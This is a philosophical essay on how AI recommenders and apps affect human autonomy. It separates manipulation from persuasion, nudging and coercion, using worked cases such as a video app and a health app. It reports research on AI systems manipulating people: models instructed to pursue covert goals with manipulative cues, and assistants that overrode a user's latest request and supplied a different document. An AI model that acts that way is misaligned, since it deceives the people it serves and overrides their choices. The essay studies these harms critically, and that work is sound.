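# Risks to human autonomy from AI-driven behaviour modification and human-machine merging

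## What autonomy is and when a changed preference is still one's own

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first meant a city's power to make its own laws. Philosophers, especially Kant, later applied it to individuals. AI systems can affect autonomy from outside, by changing what a person believes, wants and does, or from inside, when a machine becomes part of how the person thinks or moves.

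Ruth uses a video app whose recommender software predicts which videos she will watch and puts them at the top of the screen. At first it shows her the repair tutorials and local news she already likes. On Saturdays she volunteers at a food bank. A year later she mostly watches people talk about getting rich. She wants money and status, and she has quit the food bank. When friends ask about it, she says she has finally grown up.

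Paul cannot move his arms. An implant records his brain activity, and a computer turns the signal into movements of a robotic arm. Because the signal is noisy, the software also guesses what he wants and steers the arm towards it, which engineers call shared control. He has a glass of water and a cup of coffee in front of him, and he starts to reach before he has quite decided between them. The arm brings the coffee. He drinks it and doesn't mind.

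Nobody lied to Ruth or forced anything on Paul. Still, it seems fair to ask how much of the outcome was their own doing.

### The parts of autonomy

Ruth's case is mostly about where her wants come from, and Paul's is mostly about whether his actions carry out what he wants. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Prunkl (2023) calls the first concern authenticity and the second agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values, motives and reasons are in some relevant sense their own, and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which takes real options as well as the ability to choose between them.

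Prunkl drew this distinction because policy documents repeatedly blurred it. The European Commission's expert group on AI called for systems that do not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people, while other guidelines called for human control over decisions. Both demands were labelled as autonomy, but they need very different remedies. A rule against fraudulent political targeting would help voters, but a passenger who wants a driverless car to stop needs a control such as a brake pedal.

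As threats to authenticity, Prunkl lists manipulation (roughly, covert influence that exploits weak points in how people decide), beliefs formed from deceptive or skewed information, and preferences that narrow to fit the available options. As threats to agency, she lists lost opportunities, as when a racially biased algorithm keeps people from health care, and lost freedoms, as under mass surveillance. Paternalism also belongs in this second group, as does the loss of competence that might follow if people routinely hand their medical or financial decisions to machines.

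That last item, competence, fits a little awkwardly there because it matters just as much to authenticity. Competence means the understanding, planning and self-regulation a person needs to govern themselves. A person will struggle to examine her own values if she can't follow an argument, and to act on them if she can't plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) pairs competence with authenticity as the two families of conditions that theories of autonomy usually include. It makes most sense to treat competence as the basis for the other two parts.

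Autonomy can also be local or global. The encyclopedia's example is an addicted smoker who runs the rest of her life well but cannot control her smoking. It also separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of an adult who can speak for herself and answer for what she does, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Losing basic autonomy would leave Ruth unfit to sign a contract, and the app has not done that to her. The charge worth examining is the local one, that one cluster of her values, those about money and other people, is no longer hers.

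Autonomy is easy to confuse with related concepts such as liberty. Liberty concerns the ability to act without obstacles, whereas authenticity concerns the desires that move a person to act. A member of a sect whose doors are never locked has the liberty to leave, but if years of indoctrination have removed her wish to leave, she may have very little autonomy. Liberty and autonomy do overlap, since agency includes the freedom to carry out one's choices, but a person can have liberty without authenticity.

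Welfare is how well a person's life goes. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult after she has refused may save her life, and so benefit her greatly, while overriding her autonomy. John Stuart Mill counted autonomy as one of the elements of well-being. He may have been right, but gains in the other elements can still outweigh a loss of autonomy.

Privacy is control over who knows what about a person, and losing it is different from losing autonomy, or self-rule. A clerk who reads a stranger's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody has invaded her privacy without changing what she wants or does. Conversely, a supermarket can steer all its customers with one shelf layout while knowing nothing about any of them. People confuse privacy with autonomy because personal data makes tailored influence possible.

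### Approving of one's own desires

Everyone's preferences change, and other people influence most of those changes. So the fact that an app influenced Ruth doesn't settle whether her changed preference is still her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy tries to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers broadly agree on examples of undermining influences, most commonly brainwashing and addiction, but they disagree about what makes these influences undermining.

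Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer is based on how a person's desires fit together. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, illustrates the idea with different kinds of addict. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. The willing addict craves it, wants to crave it, and would do whatever it took to get the craving back if it faded. The wanton craves it and has no view about the craving. Of these, only the willing addict is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by.

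The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will. Later writers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy. Ruth counts as autonomous on that model because she wants money, wants to be the kind of person who wants money, and is wholehearted about it, which Frankfurt also requires.

Gerald Dworkin, whose early view was close to Frankfurt's, later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires but kept the requirement that they be able to ask whether they do. This is an improvement, because it concerns Ruth's ability to ask the question and leaves her answer open. It also fits people who are responsible for traits they dislike. A man may disapprove of his bad temper, but it is still his. Ruth probably meets this condition too, though. Her friends raised the question,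 and she thought about it and answered yes.

If manipulation can change a person's desires, there is no reason to think it can't also change whether she endorses them. Cyr describes a popular objection to theories like Frankfurt's, in which a person who has done something terrible might meet every condition in the theory even though recent brainwashing made the deed look like the best course. Making the conditions stricter doesn't obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy considers a manipulator skilled enough to make each of the victim's endorsements highly responsive to reasons. One could require that the person also endorse her endorsements, but then those further endorsements would need checking too, and so on without end.

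Frankfurt offers the beginning of a reply. He wrote that a person exercises freedom of the will in securing the match between his will and his second-order volitions, and that someone who lacks this freedom may feel the lack when he realises that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance" (quoted on a Pomona College course page). So Ruth may lack something without having felt the lack, which seems right. But to find out, one has to ask who brought the match about, and the theory was supposed to explain freedom by the structure of present desires, without reference to the past.

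Some evidence also suggests that people can be unreliable when explaining their own choices. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment from Lund University's Choice Blindness Lab in which participants picked the face they found most attractive, and the experimenters then handed them a different one. Most participants didn't notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it. The experiment shows that a person can sincerely claim a choice she never made and give reasons for it. It doesn't show that Ruth is making up her reasons, since choosing between photographs is very different from changing one's values.

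The way developers train AI systems on human feedback gives a further reason to distrust approval. The system produces outputs, such as two answers to the same question or a row of videos, and people react by picking the answer they prefer, pressing a thumbs-up button or simply continuing to watch. An algorithm then changes the system's internal numbers to make outputs like the favoured ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. With chatbots, developers often add a second model, called a "reward model", which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores to people's comparisons by treating the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a much higher score for A means that people will almost certainly prefer it. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. With or without a reward model, a thumbs-up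 moves the system's numbers in the same direction whether it follows careful thought or flattery.

When a person says she is happy with how she has changed, this is normally decent evidence that the change was good for her and came about in an acceptable way, partly because whatever changed her was not selecting for her saying so. Training on feedback weakens that evidence. Ruth's app trains on viewing time, a cruder signal than approval, but a system that trains on ratings selects for something very close to approval itself. (Whether such training also gives a system an incentive to change people, beyond catering to them, is a separate question.) Ruth's approval is therefore weak evidence. Her disapproval would have been much more informative, because if she kept watching unwillingly, she would closely resemble the unwilling addict.

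### How the preference arose

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a woman named Beth, whose values others covertly manipulate overnight until they match another woman's. In the morning, Beth reflects on her values and approves of them. The other woman approves of the same values, but she acquired them over years of ordinary living. If Beth's values are not her own and the other woman's are, the difference can't lie in anything now in their minds. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a number of authors draw this conclusion and hold that autonomy requires the absence of certain forms of manipulation in a person's past.

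Ruth's case resembles Beth's, except that Ruth changed slowly, which might matter. Beth had no chance to object, while Ruth had thousands, one for each video, and each time she did what she felt like doing. But none of those occasions looked like a choice about what to value, because she was deciding whether to watch a three-minute clip.

John Christman's test considers a desire's history from the person's own point of view. As Prunkl states it, a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it were she to reflect on it critically. Christman adds that the reflection must cover how she came to be as she is, and that no distorting factor may constrain it. Suppose someone shows Ruth the full record of her year, including what the app showed her, what it left out, and what it was optimised for. She might shrug and say she would have got there anyway, or she might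 feel slightly sick. Her behaviour and her answers about her values before she saw the record would be the same in either case, but on Christman's test she holds those values authentically only if she shrugs. Prunkl concludes that watching what users do cannot reveal whether a system manipulates them. Someone has to give them the chance to reflect and then ask them.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) requires, as a separate condition, that a person can in principle become aware of a shift in her values, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. The paper contrasts this historical view with a static one, on which a decision is inauthentic if it goes against the values the person holds at the time. In its example of static failure, a hiring manager who cares about fairness lets a biased program filter 250 applicants down to a handful. She is still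 committed to fairness and could act on it with better information. If that commitment had itself worn away, she would no longer have that value to appeal to. Buijsman and colleagues find altered values more worrying than lost skills, because skills can sometimes come back once the system is gone, whereas someone whose values have changed may see nothing to repair. They cite early evidence that people pick up an AI system's slant without noticing it, but offer only as a hypothesis that such shifts build up over long periods.

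Hardly anyone's values would pass a test based on their history. Suppose Ruth's parents took her to the food bank every Saturday from the age of six, praised her when she helped, and kept her away from families who thought charity was for fools. She didn't consent to this, couldn't have understood it, and had no settled values by which to judge it. If a value is inauthentic because it came from steady, unnoticed selection of what a person sees and gets praised for, then Ruth's old commitment to the food bank is as inauthentic as her new concern with money.

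How far this objection reaches depends on why manipulation seems to make people unfree. Sripada describes the main disagreement in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* Incompatibilists, who think that nobody governs herself if causes outside her control determine what she does, say that manipulated people strike us as unfree because they lack ultimate control over their actions. Many compatibilists, who think self-government can coexist with such causes, say it is because manipulation damages the victim's psychological and volitional capacities. Both answers are hard to accept in Ruth's case. If ultimate control matters, ordinary parents are in the same position as brainwashers, because no child has ultimate control over her upbringing. If damage matters, ordinary parenting mostly leaves children free, but the app also seems to leave Ruth free, because she can reason about as well as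 she could a year ago, though from different premises.

Upbringing poses less of a problem for an account of autonomy that requires less of a person's history. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) asks whether morally responsible agents need a certain kind of history or only need to lack a bad kind. He tests the options on imaginary adults who have just come into existence and so have no history. Applied to autonomy, the weaker requirement would let a child's first values count as her own even if she did nothing to earn them, as long as she did not acquire them in the wrong way. The account would then have to explain which ways of acquiring values are wrong.

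One reasonable way to judge whether a changed preference is still a person's own is to look at how the process that changed it affected her ability to question the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy gives the example of a pupil whose education indoctrinates her and leaves her unable to question her own attitudes. It seems natural to say that she is governed by the people who indoctrinated her. Parents who let a child argue back, and who expect her to meet people who think otherwise, are doing something different, even if they never ask for her consent. The entry also warns that it is very hard to separate good reasoning histories from bad ones without relying on the notion of autonomy being explained. This test seems to have that problem, since the ability to question one's attitudes looks like a form of autonomy.

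This circularity is a serious problem for someone who wants a definition, but it matters less for assessing Ruth's app. Even without a finished theory, we can check whether she can find out why a video appeared, switch the tailoring off, or see what people with other tastes see. The answers bear directly on whether she is in a position to question what happened to her.

A deeper difficulty is that the Ruth who reflects on the record of her year is today's Ruth, who will judge the process by the values it gave her. If her judgment is final, a thorough enough manipulation will pass because it will have made her approve of it. The Ruth of a year ago would have been appalled, but giving one's earlier self a veto would rule out most moral growth, including every case of a bigot who comes to see that he was wrong and is glad of it. The encyclopedia's entry makes the related point that a person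 can govern herself while abandoning her plans and even the long-term values behind them. A break with the past therefore doesn't prove interference. The current literature offers no standpoint that is Ruth's own and that the change could not have affected.

### The options on offer and the people nearby

Jon Elster thinks a preference can fail to be autonomous even if nobody implanted it. His example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which wants adjust to the available options, whereas one would hope that people pursue options because they want them.

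Two stories fit the facts about Ruth. In one, the app stopped showing her anything about her town, and she gradually stopped caring about it. In the other, the app introduced her to an ambition she had never considered, and she took to it. Only the first involves sour grapes, and even there the comparison is imperfect, because the food bank is still open on Saturdays and she knows where it is. Elster's idea applies more strongly to someone from an ethnic minority whose searches and feeds keep returning the majority's faces, music and standards of beauty, and who usually can't see what the system has filtered out. If they come to prefer what they see, the narrow selection explains a good part of that preference.

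Not all adaptation is suspicious. A runner with ruined knees who learns to love swimming has adapted to her options much as the fox did, but it would be odd to tell her that the love isn't hers. A sensible check in either case is to restore the missing options and see whether the preference lasts. If Ruth loses interest in getting rich after a month with an untailored feed, that is some evidence that her ambition depended on the tailored one. If her ambition survives, the charge of sour grapes looks weak. But Beth's implanted values would presumably also survive a month of untailored videos, so the check can detect wants that depend on a narrow set of options, not wants that someone has firmly implanted.

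Relational theorists of autonomy think the tests above focus too much on the individual. Feminist philosophers developed relational theories largely in response to cases of women who had internalised the belief that husbands have authority over wives. Such a woman might reflect on the belief, free of any obvious distortion, and approve of it. Relational theorists object that the tests would then count her as autonomous. Some therefore make social conditions part of autonomy itself. In one version, a person's social relations must leave her substantially independent of others' command. In another, she needs enough recognition from other people to trust her own judgement. Some add a requirement about content, for instance that she be able to recognise her own equal moral standing.

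For Ruth, this shifts attention to the people she spends time with and listens to. Her friends from the food bank were the people most likely to disagree with her, and she no longer sees them on Saturdays. Instead she listens to strangers who were selected by software and cannot answer her. She has no say over how the company behind the app ranks its videos. A relational theorist would count these facts against her autonomy, whatever Ruth feels on reflection, and it is hard to deny that they matter.

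It is less clear whether they matter as part of what autonomy is or only as causes of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral and political autonomy describes runaway slaves who pressed on towards freedom while everyone with power over them denied that they could decide anything for themselves. They seem to have been autonomous without that recognition. Requirements about content also have a drawback. If a woman who freely and thoughtfully enters a strict convent doesn't count as autonomous, then the word has come to mean "living in a way the theorist approves of". The same entry reports that the philosophers Khader and McGill suspect the two camps are partly talking past each other, since one wants a concept that serves the fight against oppression and the other wants one that respects competing points of view, including those of the oppressed.

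Cavalli goes further than most relational theorists. Following Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of a person outside all external influence a philosophical fantasy, he proposes treating autonomy as a process that runs through brain, body and environment, and placing people on a scale from 0 (complete determination) to 1 (self-determination). He is surely right that nobody is free of influence, and that it makes sense to protect the environments in which people form their preferences. But there is no agreed way to measure a position on such a scale. And if a recommender and its user shape each other, as he says they do, we still need a standard for telling when the shaping has wronged the user. The best candidates so far are whether she can find out about the change and whether she would still accept it if she knew how it came about.

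If Ruth fails that test because the record of her year leaves her feeling that the values are not hers, it would not follow that anyone may overrule her, for example by making her return to the food bank. Paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good, violates autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that something is lost when others override a person who is partly under outside influence, so long as she can still consider her options and choose. Ruth's failing the test is better treated as grounds for complaint against whoever runs the app, and as a reason for them to show her how the selection works and let her change it.

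## How manipulation differs from persuasion, nudging and coercion

Ruth would have a strong complaint against the company behind her video app if its software had manipulated her, but a weak one if it had only given her good reasons to want money. Nearly all writers on manipulation distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they agree much less about what it is.

Helen's case is simpler than Ruth's because it concerns a single habit. She would like to walk for half an hour a day, mostly doesn't, and installs a health app to help. The software could get her out of the door in several ways:

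- It shows her sound medical evidence that walking protects the heart.
- It puts a walk in her calendar every day at noon, which she can delete with one tap.
- It estimates her mood from how she uses her phone and sends prompts when she is low, because she is more likely to go along with them then.
- It tells her that her friend Carol is disappointed in her for skipping yesterday's walk, when Carol has said nothing of the sort.
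- It locks her phone until she has walked.

If all of these work equally well, Helen walks the same distance whichever one the software uses, so they must differ in how they influence her.

### Evidence, defaults, lies and locks

Showing Helen the medical evidence is rational persuasion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines this as trying to influence someone by offering reasons they can evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), adds that the persuader's goals must be transparent and that the persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Helen must therefore be able to read the evidence and still decide to stay on the sofa because of her bad knee.

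Locking Helen's phone until she walks is coercion, at least if she badly needs the phone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) adopts the philosopher Allen Wood's definition, under which a coercer leaves a person with only one acceptable choice. Coercion relies on the person's reasoning and doesn't damage it. Helen correctly sees that walking is the only sensible way to get her phone back. If she would happily spend the evening with a book instead, the lock only puts some pressure on her.

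The noon walk in the calendar is a nudge, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced. A nudge deliberately changes the setting in which someone chooses, such as the order of dishes on a menu or the default option. It makes one choice more likely without removing the others or changing what they cost. As defenders of nudges point out, every setting steers people somewhere, since a calendar has to start out either with the walk or without it. But this doesn't excuse every way of steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man on a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

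The mood-timed prompts are closer to what Yeung (2016) calls a hypernudge, in which software finds correlations in data that nobody would otherwise notice and uses them to steer people's attention and decisions in directions the designer prefers. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level does so for every customer, and anyone can see where the fruit is. Helen's software can pick a different moment for each user and change it next week, so she would struggle to find the pattern even if she compared notes with friends. The company may struggle too. Carroll and colleagues cite Willis's argument that firms using this sort of targeting generate so many versions of their product that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

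Inventing Carol's disappointment is deception, which means deliberately getting someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A deceiver can do this without lying. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Like Susser and colleagues, they treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also influence someone's desires, emotions or habits of thought without creating a false belief.

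### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing her. The weaknesses may be common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to her. People who find out afterwards feel played. The mood-timed prompts fit this description almost perfectly.

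The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses more on the state of mind that the influence produces. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. On his 1996 definition, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. Carol's invented disappointment gives Helen a false belief and unwarranted guilt. Nagging is harder to fit into this definition, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and may say nothing untrue. In his 2025 version, Noggle therefore adds giving in against one's better judgement to the mistakes a manipulator can induce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether nagging and similar pressure work that way.

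In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chose the method. M aims to manipulate S if and only if M aims for S to do, think or feel b by some method m, and M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons she may have for b. Helen has excellent reasons to walk, and the app's designers may know them. They are still manipulators if they chose the low-mood prompts without caring whether the prompts would show her those reasons. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and manipulators often take great pains.

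Here is roughly how the definitions classify the app's methods.

| Is it manipulation? | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence | No | No | Yes, if the designers use it only because it works |
| Noon walk in the calendar | Perhaps, if it works unnoticed | Probably not | Yes, if they chose it only because it works |
| Mood-timed prompts | Yes | Only if they lead her into a mistake | Yes, if they chose them only because they work |
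| Carol's invented disappointment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locked phone | No, because it is open | Not if giving in is sensible | It can be, since the category may include coercion |

Klenk's answer about the evidence looks odd. He borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks sound arguments will win. Suppose, similarly, that Helen's app tests dozens of messages and sends her medical evidence because it works slightly better than flattery. She reads it, finds it convincing, and walks. It's hard to say what she has to complain about. But if flattery works better next month, she will get flattery, which seems like a reason to trust the app less.

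Part of the disagreement arises because acting manipulatively is different from successfully manipulating someone. Klenk acknowledges that he defines only manipulative action and leaves open what it takes for someone to be manipulated, whereas Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. It is consistent to say that the company acted manipulatively but that Helen, who weighed good evidence and agreed with it, was not manipulated.

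Some accounts also attach more blame to the word "manipulation" than others do. Susser and colleagues find the cafeteria's placement of fruit plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias, whereas nutrition labels help people think. They hold that manipulation always does some harm, though a benefit can justify it. Klenk treats the term as morally neutral and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents manipulate young children. Both could therefore call the app's noon walk manipulative but permissible.

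### When an insurer sets the goal

Now suppose Helen's health insurer takes over the app. The insurer raises the target to two hours a day because customers who walk that much make fewer claims, but the app still labels the target "your goal".

Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. Helen asked for help with half an hour. Her request plausibly covers the noon walk, and might even cover the lock if she set it up herself because she didn't trust her later self. It doesn't cover two hours, and the same lock is coercion if the insurer controls it.

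The insurer's involvement also affects whether the mood-timed prompts count as manipulation. When the goal was her own, giving in to a prompt meant doing what she already thought best, which would be hard to call a mistake on Noggle's account unless the prompt also made her feel something unwarranted. If she now gives in and walks for two hours on a sore knee against her better judgement, she makes the mistake his 2025 definition describes.

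The insurer could instead offer her a lower premium. That isn't a nudge, because it changes what the options cost, and on most accounts it isn't manipulation either if the insurer is open about the terms. But a high enough surcharge for staying at home would be coercion, because it would leave her only one acceptable option.

Carol's disappointment is as false as before, and the app's original kind purpose didn't make it harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, but stays away because a friend manipulates her. The friend probably did the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

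In that example, the manipulation protects a decision the woman had made for herself. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, goes further. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate, empirical proof. This seems right about autonomy over a whole life but less convincing about a particular decision. Helen can run her life well and still have walked on Tuesday because of a friend's made-up disappointment.

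Carroll and colleagues set out four criteria for manipulation by AI systems (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), without claiming that these form a definition. The insurer's takeover is mainly relevant to incentive and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, a path then leads from the system's action to its reward through the person's behaviour or state of mind. In Helen's app, the path runs from the prompt to her willingness to walk, then to her steps and the app's reward. The path existed before the insurer took over, but the reward now depends on a goal that she doesn't share. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since a poorly trained system may never act on it, and it isn't strictly necessary, since a system acting at random could produce a manipulative message.

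Harm is also hard to assess. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. But "without it" could mean no app, a rival's app or the same app sending prompts at random. Someone also has to weigh the effects on Helen's heart against those on her knee and her evenings. And some products are meant to influence people. Software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it must change their beliefs to be useful.

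### Software that intends nothing

Perhaps nobody at the company decided to target Helen's low moods. The software tried prompts at various times, measured how far she walked, and kept the times that worked. Yet Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reads Noggle as also requiring intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and accept that software like this never manipulates anyone. One could also say that software manipulates in a looser sense, that its influence only resembles manipulation, or that the manipulation traces back to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. Klenk replaces intention with function. A subscription that is easy to start and frustrating to cancel has the function of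 keeping customers in, and this explains its design even if no particular person intended it. On that view, the prompts can be manipulative because their function is to produce steps, and their timing isn't explained by any role in showing Helen her reasons.

Carroll and colleagues keep intent as a condition for manipulation, but define it so that a system without a mind can meet it. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They worry that without a condition like this, accidents would count as manipulation. For example, software that tries random times may hit Helen's worst evening of the year by chance.

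They report a more detailed proposal by Ashton, on which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Helen's app may well meet these conditions for her steps. It's less clear that it meets them for her low mood, because the software may have no estimate of mood, only a finding that slow scrolling late at night predicts a long walk after a prompt. A test based on work by Kenton and colleagues can settle this without inspecting the software's internals. The tester changes the situation so that late prompts no longer get Helen out of the door, then checks whether the software moves them to times when she has become easier to influence, which would show that the original timing was not accidental.

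This is the right sort of evidence to ask for because it shows whether Helen is dealing with a fluke or a pattern, but it doesn't show who is to blame. Carroll and colleagues rightly insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers. A company chooses to remain ignorant of its software's methods when it trains the software on step counts alone and never checks how it gets them.

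In experiments with six language models, *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) found that assistants sometimes overrode a user's latest request based on the picture of the user they had built up in earlier exchanges. Some resisted the request, and others provided a different document. In a follow-up study with 360 people, 75.0% of those given a suspension letter instead of the requested cancellation letter sent it, including 11 who still gave cancellation as their final intention. In the model experiments, no human manipulator had to choose the swap, and the swap gave the user no reasons. For the 11 people, the substitution changed what they did but not what they wanted, so it is mostly a failure of agency, and many of the definitions of manipulation fit it poorly.

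### Whether disclosure removes the manipulation

Suppose each prompt Helen receives includes a note: "You seem low. We send these when you are low because you are more likely to go." On the hidden-influence account, the prompts no longer manipulate her if she understands the note. As Susser and colleagues explain, once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide.

Klenk thinks this counts against the account. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see the car. If she sees through him, the account implies that he didn't manipulate her, so whether he manipulates her depends partly on how alert or lucky she is. Klenk also worries that governments would then find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to restrain the people who use them. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this, because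 they are willing to call someone who keeps trying such tactics manipulative and deny only that he has succeeded.

That answer doesn't help with people who see the influence clearly and give in anyway. Klenk's example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who knows about an influence is open to persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and a victim of coercion if they don't. Zaire doesn't assent, but nobody has taken away any of her options. "Manipulation" is the natural word for influence like this, which is open and unwelcome but not coercive.

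Disclosure does more against tactics that work only if the person doesn't know about them. Helen won't feel guilty about a message reading "Carol is disappointed in you (we made this up)". The noon walk may well keep working after the app explains it, because leaving a default alone takes no effort and pointing out a low mood doesn't lift it.

It is also unclear what a company would have to disclose. Carroll and colleagues mention whether a system is operating at all, how it decides, and how its developers trained it, but they doubt that any of these is the essential one in every context. Even the developers may not understand a system's strategy. Asking users doesn't settle it, since they can be wrong about the software, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models.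 Such a tool could help a good deal with tactics that rely on going unnoticed, but perhaps less in Zaire's case, since Zaire had already noticed.

### A line too blurred to use

It may be impossible to draw the line between manipulation and other influence clearly enough for it to be useful. Some philosophers think manipulation cannot be defined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman holds that none of the usual features, such as deceptiveness or pressure, is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen holds that influences only resemble the standard examples to varying degrees, with no clear boundary. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, because many real exchanges contain both. A fitness coach,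 for example, can cite proven health benefits and appeal to guilt in the same conversation.

This is a problem for anyone who has to enforce a rule. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that organisations can't meaningfully measure compliance without explicit criteria for when an AI agent's behaviour, including manipulation, becomes harmful. Broad definitions of manipulation don't supply these criteria, and Klenk admits that his own view risks counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

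The best reply is that many decisions don't depend on where the boundary lies. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Some rules need no theory of manipulation at all. One is that software may not invent statements from a user's friends, which every account above condemns. Another is that users can always lift a lock on their own phones. Nobody wants to ban true medical evidence, including Klenk, who thinks that calling it manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

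Researchers can also measure manipulation before philosophers agree on how to define it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants. In one condition they told the model to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative cues, and in another they gave it only the goal. They counted the cues separately from changes in what people believed and did, and found that the frequency of cues didn't consistently predict success. Rule-makers therefore have to decide whether to regulate the attempt or the result, and the EU's AI Act leans towards the result. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as these researchers think, a rule that requires serious harm will miss a lot of it.

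The reply is least helpful with the mood-timed prompts, where the accounts do conflict. Here it seems sensible to follow the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The insurer's software found the moments when Helen was least able to refuse, and used them for a goal she hadn't chosen. She can object to that without settling what to call it. If the goal were her own, and she knew about the timing and could switch it off, most of the objection would go away.

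## How learning systems come to change the people they predict

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that large internet platforms profit from changing how people behave. According to Shmueli and Tafti's summary of her argument in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020), the platforms turn user data into "prediction products", such as the probability that someone will buy something or stop using a service. They sell these to advertisers, insurers, political consultants and governments. More accurate predictions are worth more to buyers, and a platform can improve accuracy by collecting more data, building better models or steering people towards doing what it predicted. Zuboff's examples of steering include inserting a phrase into someone's news feed and choosing when a "buy" button appears on a phone.

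If she is right, the companies behind Ruth's video app and Helen's health app could have a financial reason to change their users, even if nobody at either company has a view about what Ruth should value or how far Helen should walk.

### Making a prediction come true

Shmueli and Tafti put the idea into statistical terms. In their fictitious example, a ride-hailing company wants to sell risk scores for its drivers to an insurer. They agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The company predicts each driver's app use a week ahead for a sample of drivers. During that week, it adjusts the notifications it sends to move each driver's app use towards the prediction. When the insurer checks the results, the predictions look very accurate. But the adjustments have made some drivers with high scores more dangerous, which is against the insurer's interests.

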